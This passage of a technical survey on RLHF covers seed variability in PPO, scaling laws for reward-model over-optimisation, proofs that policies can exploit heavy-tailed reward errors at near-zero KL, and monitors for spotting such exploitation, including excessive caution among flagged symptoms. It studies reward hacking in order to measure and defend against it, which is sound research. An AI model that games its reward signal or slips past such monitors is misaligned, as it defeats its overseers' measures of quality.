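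Reward models with nearly equal accuracy may still disagree on unusual text. The accuracy of the four 1-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points on Reddit posts and 1.3 points on news articles, which none of them had trained on. Some of the increase is due to the smaller size of the news set.

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries of a post, their top choices differed more than half the time. During PPO on the Reddit task that Huang and colleagues used, the reward models' rankings of the policy's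 responses became less similar, especially with a weak KL penalty. The policy became closely tuned to the reward model used to train it.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found similar disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

These results make flawed reward models a plausible cause of the Pythia outliers, but they do not prove it. Pythia reward models of the same size all came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with shared pretraining agree more and tend to overrate the same responses, so the four smallest Pythia reward models may have shared the flaw that two policies exploited.

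Huang and colleagues published the checkpoints, so researchers could score the run-together summaries with the other three reward models of the same size. If only the run's own reward model gave them high scores, that model's seed would be the likely cause. If all four did, the other runs could have exploited the same flaw and avoided it by chance. A fuller experiment would run PPO with four new seeds on each of the four sets of reference and reward models, for a total of 16 runs.

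An experiment can also vary the seed in only the last stage of training, though this gives a narrower result. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) does this from one shared starting model and reports accuracies of 67.2%, 67.7% and 69.2%. The paper notes that this spread does not measure how much the full pipeline would vary.

### Seed variation in newer experiments

Most later experiments start every seed from the same checkpoint and use automatically checkable rewards, which removes the reward model as a source of variation. The differences between seeds are then usually small. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of each method on mathematics gave average scores of 49.5% to 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% to 51.2% for VC-PPO, a variant of PPO. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds is about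 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and below 0.5 at 32 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds for two reinforcement learning methods that teach a 3-billion-parameter model to search for answers, compared with 0.7 for a supervised method.

Sampling luck alone can produce large differences. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to optimise an image that the model receives as input. The seed changes only the order of the prompts and the sampled responses. On four of five tasks, the standard deviation over three seeds was between 1.7 and 3.1 points for the smallest model. On the fifth, a tool-use task, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%.

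Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied GRPO to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining, using school mathematics problems, and found that some seeds failed almost completely. From a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad seed had nearly identical training rewards, so the failure was visible only on held-out problems. Rewards on those problems separated midway through training, and the bad seed reached only 10%, all of it for using the correct answer format. The problem disappeared for checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining.

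Weaker models thus seem more sensitive to the seed, which fits the Pythia results. Outlying seeds also occur in pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining of five small Pythia models with nine new seeds each and found mostly consistent training with a few outlying runs.

The small spreads on mathematics and code are weak evidence about RLHF, because the policy has fewer errors to exploit when answers can be checked than when a learned reward model scores them. They are also spreads in accuracy, not KL. Nobody seems to have repeated the Pythia experiment at a larger scale with several PPO seeds and a fixed reward model.

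Some recent work does not measure variation between runs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains five small models, including two Pythias, with PPO on three collections of text. For Pythia-410M on Wikipedia articles, PPO lowered the average reward model score by 1.04 points, with a p-value below 0.001. The paper calculates its intervals from the spread across prompts, so the p-value means that this particular trained model would also score lower on other prompts, but a model trained with another seed might have improved.

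In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the ±3.4-point margin from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

### Keeping the best seed

Researchers often deal with unreliable runs by training several and keeping the best. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless and measured how much of its other abilities it lost. PPO remained unstable even with a KL penalty and preliminary fine-tuning on preferred responses, so after choosing their settings, they ran it with three seeds and kept the best models.

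Training three runs and keeping the best is a reasonable way to obtain a good model, and Lin and colleagues state openly that they did it. But the result no longer describes an ordinary run. If a quarter of runs fail independently, all three fail only 1.6% of the time, while someone who follows the same recipe once faces a 25% risk. Even without failures, the best of three runs from a normal distribution lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so comparing it with a single run of another method is unfair.

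The criterion for choosing the best seed matters even more. Among the four smallest Pythia runs, picking the run with the highest penalised reward would have selected one of the two broken models. Keeping the best seed is safe only if the seeds are ranked by an independent measure of quality.

Bansal and colleagues also report results from the favourable seed for their early checkpoints, so the improvement from about 2% to 18% after 4 billion tokens of pretraining applies only to runs that worked. They disclose this and show results from an unfavourable seed in an appendix.

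A single seed can also make a method look better than it is, even if nobody chose that seed for its result. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, the modified version solved 4.4 percentage points more problems at least once in 256 attempts. The gains with two other seeds were 3.4 and 2.3 points, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the main result suggests. With a single attempt per problem, the modified version gained 1.0 points in the main experiment but lost 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other seeds. *LODESTAR*, by contrast, uses the median run of three for its main tests.

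### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds needed depends on whether researchers want to compare averages or detect occasional failures. To compare averages, suppose that runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1 point, roughly the upper end of the small spreads above. Two single runs will then differ by at least 2 points about 16% of the time. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, rejects a claimed 2-point gain in accuracy that rests on one seed. It accepts a single seed for quantities such as generation speed, where repeated measurements within one run can show that the variation is small. Researchers still report single-seed results. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), for example, bases its main results on one run for each combination of method, task and model.

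Detecting failures usually takes more runs. If each run diverges with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent seeds show no divergence is $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of runs that diverge | Chance that three seeds show none | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 25% | 42% | 11 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |

Three successful runs are weak evidence that a training recipe is stable, because a recipe that fails on a quarter of random seeds will still succeed in all three runs 42% of the time.

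A few observed failures do not determine the failure rate precisely either. Two of the four runs with the smallest Pythia models failed, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%. None of the eight runs with larger models failed, which gives an interval of 0% to 37%. The two intervals overlap widely, so the data are compatible with the same failure rate at every size.

Averages can hide such failures. Suppose 15 of 20 runs have a win rate of 60% and the other five have a win rate of 15%. The mean is 49% with a standard error of 4.5 points, which looks like a precise measurement of a mediocre method, although no run scored close to 49%. More runs would shrink the standard error, but the next run would still have a one-in-four chance of failing.

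The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) warns that this interval can mislead with only ten seeds and instead uses bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. The paper reports the median and interquartile range for running times, which can include extreme values. Neither method can reveal a failure that did not occur in the sample. If three seeds all succeed, for example, every bootstrap sample contains only successes.

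PPO results are more informative if researchers plot each seed's KL and reward as a separate curve and list its final quality, judged independently, next to its penalised reward. They should also report how many runs they started and how many failed, using a definition of failure chosen before training. If they kept only the best run, they should say how they chose it. Huang and colleagues included their failed seeds, which is why we know about the two outlying Pythia runs.

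## How much over-optimisation does a given KL predict?

Engineers often take a high KL as a sign of over-optimisation, as Huang, Liu and von Werra did with the KL of 17.5 nats in their GPT-2 XL run. Researchers at OpenAI have measured how quality usually changes as the KL rises, and their formulas roughly predict the harm at a given KL. The harm also depends heavily on the reward model and on how the policy changed to reach that KL.

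### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

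They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result. One method was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy.

Both methods first raised the gold score and later lowered it. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gains in gold score followed

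$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in most of these runs.

Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

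The curves also hold only on average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

### Where the peak lies

Setting the derivative of the reinforcement learning curve to zero gives $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the gold score peaks at

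$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1,$$

where the gain is $\beta d^*$. Dividing the curve by this maximum leaves a shape with no free constants,

$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}}{R_{\max}} = x\,(1 - \log x), \qquad x = d/d^*.$$

The curve is flat around its peak and returns to zero at $x = e$, where the KL is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero when the KL is only four times its value at that peak.

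The paper plots the fitted constants instead of listing them, but according to OpenAI's earlier post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation usually reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. A peak at 10 nats means $\alpha/\beta = 1 + \log\sqrt{10} = 2.15$. The table uses this ratio and shows how much the prediction changes if $\beta$ is 10% higher or lower. Each entry is a share of the maximum gain on its curve.

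| Reference KL (nats) | β 10% higher (peak at 6.8) | α/β = 2.15 (peak at 10) | β 10% lower (peak at 16.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| 17.5 | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 44% | 76% |
| 85 | −94% | −20% | 39% |

A KL of 17.5 nats reduces the gain by at most 16% in any of the three columns, so on these curves it is weak evidence of serious over-optimisation. However, the 10-nat peak comes from other tasks and may not hold for the sentiment task's 24-token continuations.

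At 50 nats, the prediction ranges from none of the gain remaining to three quarters of it, because a small change in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. The two Pythia outliers, at about 50 and 85 nats, did worse than the middle column would suggest, perhaps because their reward models were weak and the peak therefore came at a much lower KL.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models made the policy harder to over-optimise. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A lower $\beta$ makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL. In the table above, a 10% reduction in $\beta$ moves the peak from 10 to 16 nats and raises the maximum gain by 14%.

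More comparisons also helped, though the constants followed no equally clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance whatever their size. Repetition did not make up for missing data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

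Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, using a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the KL level off earlier but didn't change the gold score at any given KL, so it worked much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

They warn that this result may depend strongly on the training settings. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but may need more training steps to reach that KL.

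If the gold score depends only on the KL, a policy whose KL spikes and then returns to a low value should recover its quality. The experiments do not test this, because the KL rose almost steadily in all of them. The gold score may also depend on how the policy reached a given KL. PPO's limit on the size of each update slows the growth of the reference KL, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why. A KL reached in a few large steps might therefore do more harm than the same KL reached gradually.

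### Reward and the square root of KL

The formulas use $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while the expected reward changes in proportion to it. The square-root relation is exact if the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting that distribution up by $a$ standard deviations gives a KL of $a^2/2$ nats, so the largest gain any policy can achieve at a KL of $K$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same limit for the gold reward in a model with normally distributed rewards. The limit is 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats and 5.9 at 17.5 nats.

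Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model's score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as they trained a helpful and harmless assistant. Gao and colleagues saw roughly the same relation in their proxy reward models' scores, apart from a bend at low KL and occasional outliers with very small reward models and datasets, but could not find a formula that predicted those scores well. Zheng and colleagues report that the relation is weak in smaller models, where most of the published spikes occurred.

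Where the score is proportional to the square root of KL, a jump in KL from 6 to 17.5 nats should raise the score by about 70%, since $\sqrt{17.5/6} = 1.71$. So when KL and score rise together, the policy may simply have moved further along its usual course.

The KL curve also steepens in a healthy run. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With that growth, a policy that reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps reaches 17.5 after about 1,320, without any spike.

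### Why equal KLs can do unequal harm

Best-of-n sampling offers a yardstick for KL values, because its KL follows from n alone. Rank the reference model's responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of n then has the density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank $u$, where a single response has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

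since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best response. The formula is exact if responses never tie and an upper limit if they do. With only two equally likely responses, for example, the KL can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 108 million | 17.5 |

With best-of-n, a KL of 17.5 nats would correspond to choosing the best of about 100 million responses, but PPO selects much less strongly per nat. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score took far more KL to rise, and later to fall, with PPO than with best-of-n. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare different optimisation methods.

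Part of PPO's KL can come from changes that don't affect quality. Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally good wordings at 25 places in a response, each with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first wording has a KL of $25\log 2 \approx 17.3$ nats, but its responses are as good as the reference model's. A policy that answers every prompt with "I don't know", a response the reference model gives 1% of the time, has a KL of only 4.6 nats but is useless.

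Models trained in the same way can also differ in how much they over-optimise at a given KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards the policy for varied choices and uses no reference model. The KL of Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters grew roughly linearly without an immediate collapse, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at similar KLs. Even a clipping range of $10^{-4}$ did not stop that model's drift. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate.

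### When a small KL is no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can exploit a reward model almost without limit even at a KL close to zero. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error, and examines how often extreme errors occur.

The answer depends on whether the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If it is, and its mean is finite, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. This theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF, but not that errors are independent of quality. If quality is light-tailed, its average must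 return to the reference model's level as the KL approaches zero, so the extra reward is all error in that limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme responses more common. Suppose that under the reference model, a response scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, which gives an average score of 1.5. The policy raises the probability of scoring above some threshold $t$ to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

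| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it: reference model | Share: policy | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |

The average score rises about elevenfold in every row, while the KL shrinks towards zero down the table. In the last row, 99.99% of the policy's responses are the same as before, so typical quality cannot have improved. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 points would require a KL of 150 nats.

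The theorem shows that such policies exist, but PPO has to find them by sampling. In a run of a million responses, the reference model would have a 0.1% chance of writing anything above the second row's threshold. Kwa and colleagues think that both reward and KL are more likely to grow during training with a fixed penalty. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL at a target, as the adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the policy reaches that target, it can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

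Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the scores of a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify.

They also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method for constructing adversarial text. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL of 13.35 nats, which makes it a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

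Kwa and colleagues show that, in theory, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for normal distributions. If quality and error have equal variance, for example, half of any rise in the proxy score reflects better quality, and the gold score never falls.

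Quality fell in their experiments, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Both papers suggest that errors may depend on quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from text unlike the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how little the reward model's error has to depend on quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes large errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all responses with extreme scores are still mediocre ones with a large positive error, because excellent responses are rarer. The paper gives the average quality in the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the highest total scores tend to come from responses near the upper edge of that range,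 but quality stops improving in either case.

### A penalty that notices rare exploits

KL misses the exploits in the table because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making a response ten million times as common costs only 16 nats each time the policy writes it, and the policy writes it rarely. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big)^2\Big].$$

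From the first row of the table to the last, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises from 100 to 316 and then 3,162, while the KL falls.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose this penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of that error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the worst case gives

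$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

A policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot be worse than the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy already guarantees a gain of zero. In the proxy's original units, the weight on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the exploit in the first row of the table would gain about 15 points and incur a penalty of 75. The argument requires only a finite standard deviation, so it applies to many, but not all, heavy-tailed rewards.

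The guarantee is very conservative. For best-of-n sampling, $\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$, or roughly n/2. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the inequality guarantees a gain of 0.66 standard deviations at n = 16. At n = 64, where the KL is only 3.2 nats, it guarantees no gain, although the true gain would be about 2.1 standard deviations if quality and error were both normal.

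Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan report that the chi-squared approach also worked in practice. They compared chi-squared and KL penalties over a range of strengths, with five random seeds each, and found that policies trained without any penalty exploited the reward in every environment. For RLHF, they tried weights as low as 0.0001 times the proxy's standard deviation, far below what the theorem would imply for most proxies.

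### Newer tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments used Reddit summaries, three sizes of Pythia and seven penalty strengths, with GPT-4 as the judge. Under a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs were best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the KL rose. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs and was over-optimised almost immediately.

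The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The data support a curve with a peak but don't determine its exact shape, and the two formulas differ greatly beyond the peak. If both peaked at 10 nats, a policy at 50 nats would keep 44% of the maximum gain under the reinforcement learning formula, but under the best-of-n formula it would fall below the initial policy by about half the maximum gain.

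Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 paper had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ was significant only for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels.

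Their theory also suggests a KL budget that grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. That budget doesn't transfer directly to PPO, because the experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights stored responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Both gain more reward per nat than PPO, and neither trains a policy, so KL spikes could not occur.

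Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy for 6,000 steps in each of four rounds. Before each round, they collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round.

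The 2022 formula predicts a similar pattern. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gain is $\beta d\log k$ larger than with a single round. At the distance where the single-round gain peaks, going from one round to two adds 69% of the single-round maximum, a third round adds 41% and a fourth adds 29%.

Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight seeds, more than most studies of this kind. But to draw their curves, they grouped the measurements from all seeds by KL and averaged the gold scores in each group. A run that jumped from 5 to 20 nats within a few updates would contribute a few points to the high-KL groups, where they would be averaged with points from runs that got there slowly. Researchers could use the same records to test whether a jump does extra harm by comparing the gold scores of the two kinds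 of run at equal KL.

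## How can over-optimisation be told apart from failed optimisation during a run?

Gao and colleagues could see quality fall because they scored the policy with a gold reward model throughout training. An ordinary run has no gold model. It logs the KL, the score and the training loss, and very different developments can produce the same KL curve.

### Four cases behind one KL curve

In the table, quality means quality as rated by people or by a model not used in training. The diagnoses assume that a check on fresh samples has already ruled out an error in the KL estimate.

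| Reference KL | Score | Quality | Diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation | Read the highest-scoring responses and find the earlier checkpoint that the judge rates best |
| Rises | Falls | Usually falls | Failed optimisation | Look at the update KL, clip fraction and critic error just before the score fell |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Useful learning | Continue, and repeat the judgement at a later checkpoint |
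| Flat | Flat or rising | Quality or diversity falls | Degradation that the KL misses | Compare responses to the same prompt and to different prompts, and split the log by type of prompt |

The training log alone is often enough to tell over-optimisation from failed optimisation. If the KL rises and the score falls, the penalised reward falls whatever the value of $\beta$, so the run is failing at the objective it was trained on. In over-optimisation, the optimiser is successfully improving the wrong objective, so the penalised reward usually keeps rising, as it did in the two over-optimised Pythia runs.

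A rising score doesn't rule out failed optimisation. At $\beta = 0.05$, a jump from 10 to 50 nats adds 2 points to the KL penalty, so if the score rises by only 1 point, the penalised reward falls by 1 point. If an adaptive controller is changing $\beta$, engineers should compare checkpoints at a single value of it. Small falls are often noise, since with 128 responses per batch and a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two batch averages has a standard error of 0.125.

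Over-optimisation is harder to distinguish from useful learning than from failed optimisation, because the KL, the score and the penalised reward can rise during both over-optimisation and useful learning. Telling these two apart requires an independent judgement or a proxy for one.

### A run with healthy curves and no better answers

Zheng and colleagues documented such a run with "vanilla" PPO, without the extra stabilising measures they later tested. Their policy and reference model both started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA, fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. Professional annotators compared pairs of responses, and the reward model learned from 30,000 of these comparisons. The critic started from the reward model's weights. There were 20,000 training prompts on helpfulness and 8,000 on harmlessness, though most of these experiments used a random subset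 of the Chinese data. Each iteration sampled 128 responses, and the policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the responses. When the reward stopped tracking human judgements, KL divergence and response length rose markedly, while perplexity, which measures the policy's uncertainty about its own text, fell markedly. The distribution of scores on a random subset of validation prompts kept its shape while training was stable and later developed a long tail.

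Zheng and colleagues interpret these measurements as "pattern collapse", in which the policy settles into fixed patterns that exploit the reward model, and its responses move outside the range of text that the reward model can score reliably.

Their inspection of the reward model supports this. They looked at the Chinese test pairs on which the model disagreed most with people, and in each pair it preferred a notably longer response that contained some invented or false claims. For example, one response about the gymnast Zou Kai gave the wrong birth date and birthplace, yet scored far higher than a shorter, correct one. Training a policy on such scores rewards long responses. Counting phrases that recur in answers to unrelated prompts would measure fixed patterns directly, which length and perplexity don't.

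The researchers found these signals by comparing good and bad policies after training, so the signals were fitted to those runs. They also saw similar early changes in length and perplexity in every PPO variant they tried, including the stable ones. A rule that stops runs based on those two curves alone would therefore stop good runs too.

Unsurprisingly, the training loss gave no warning. With whitened advantages, the policy loss on the first pass over a batch is zero, however good or bad the responses are. The critic's loss measures how well the critic predicts returns, which are easier to predict when the policy repeats one high-scoring pattern.

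High reward model accuracy before the run does not guarantee good PPO results. After 200 steps of training, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through its data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

### Perplexity, length and reward tails

It may seem odd that the policy became more certain while its KL rose, but the two are directly connected. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the policy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For responses of $T$ tokens,

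$$\text{KL} \approx T\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{P_\pi},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the policy's perplexity on its own responses and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's perplexity on the same text. The KL can therefore rise because responses get longer, because the policy becomes more certain, or because the reference model finds the text less likely.

Suppose responses have 100 tokens, with a perplexity of 4.0 under the policy and 4.4 under the reference model. The KL is then 9.5 nats. If the length doubles and the policy's perplexity falls to 3.0, the KL rises to 77 nats, even though perplexity under the reference model is still 4.4.

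Engineers can compute $P_{\text{ref}}$ from log-probabilities that the program already stores. If $P_{\text{ref}}$ stays level while KL rises, the policy is writing longer or more predictable text, but still in ordinary language. If it climbs, the policy is producing text that is improbable under the reference model, such as the run-together words in the Pythia summaries. Neither result shows whether the answers are good, because learning to answer well also tends to make a policy more certain, and a fluent, repetitive answer can have a low $P_{\text{ref}}$.

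The tail of the scores helps show whether a rise in the average is widespread or comes from a few responses. The average can rise by half a point because every response improves by half a point, or because 5% of responses gain ten points and the rest stay the same. The median moves only in the first case. A rise concentrated in a few responses is more suspicious, but it is easy to investigate by reading them. The top 1% of a batch of 128 is about one response, so a useful estimate of the tail needs ten batches or more.

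In Zheng and colleagues' run, the long tail appeared after the collapse, so it is more useful for confirming a collapse than for warning of one. They argue that different prompts have different maximum rewards, so the best checkpoint should come before the collapse. The tail also doesn't test the previous section's theorem on heavy-tailed rewards, because that theorem concerns the scores of responses from the reference model, not the trained policy.

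### Detectors inside the reward model

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for over-optimisation in a reward model's internal representation of a response. An ordinary reward model can use any feature that helps it predict the training comparisons, including accidental ones such as length. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector of random numbers whose averages and spreads depend on the text, and a small network computes the score from that vector. During training, a penalty reduces the information in the vector that isn't needed to predict the preferred response.

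The researchers trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with PPO and asked GPT-4 to flag over-optimised responses. The criteria were excessive caution, departure from the user's intent, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses GPT-4 flagged were far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's vector space.

To follow this during training, they group the policy's responses into clusters and compute

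$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in cluster $i$ and $d_i$ the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model. In a run trained on an ordinary reward model, this cluster separation index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM was only an observer in that run, so the method can monitor training on another reward model. Because the index is a sum, doubling the number of responses doubles it, and engineers must use the same sample size each time.

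Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a measure that has a natural scale. They describe the starting model's responses by their average vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compute each new response's Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

This distance measures a shift relative to the starting model's usual variation in that direction. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, and as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response can be assigned a p-value. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

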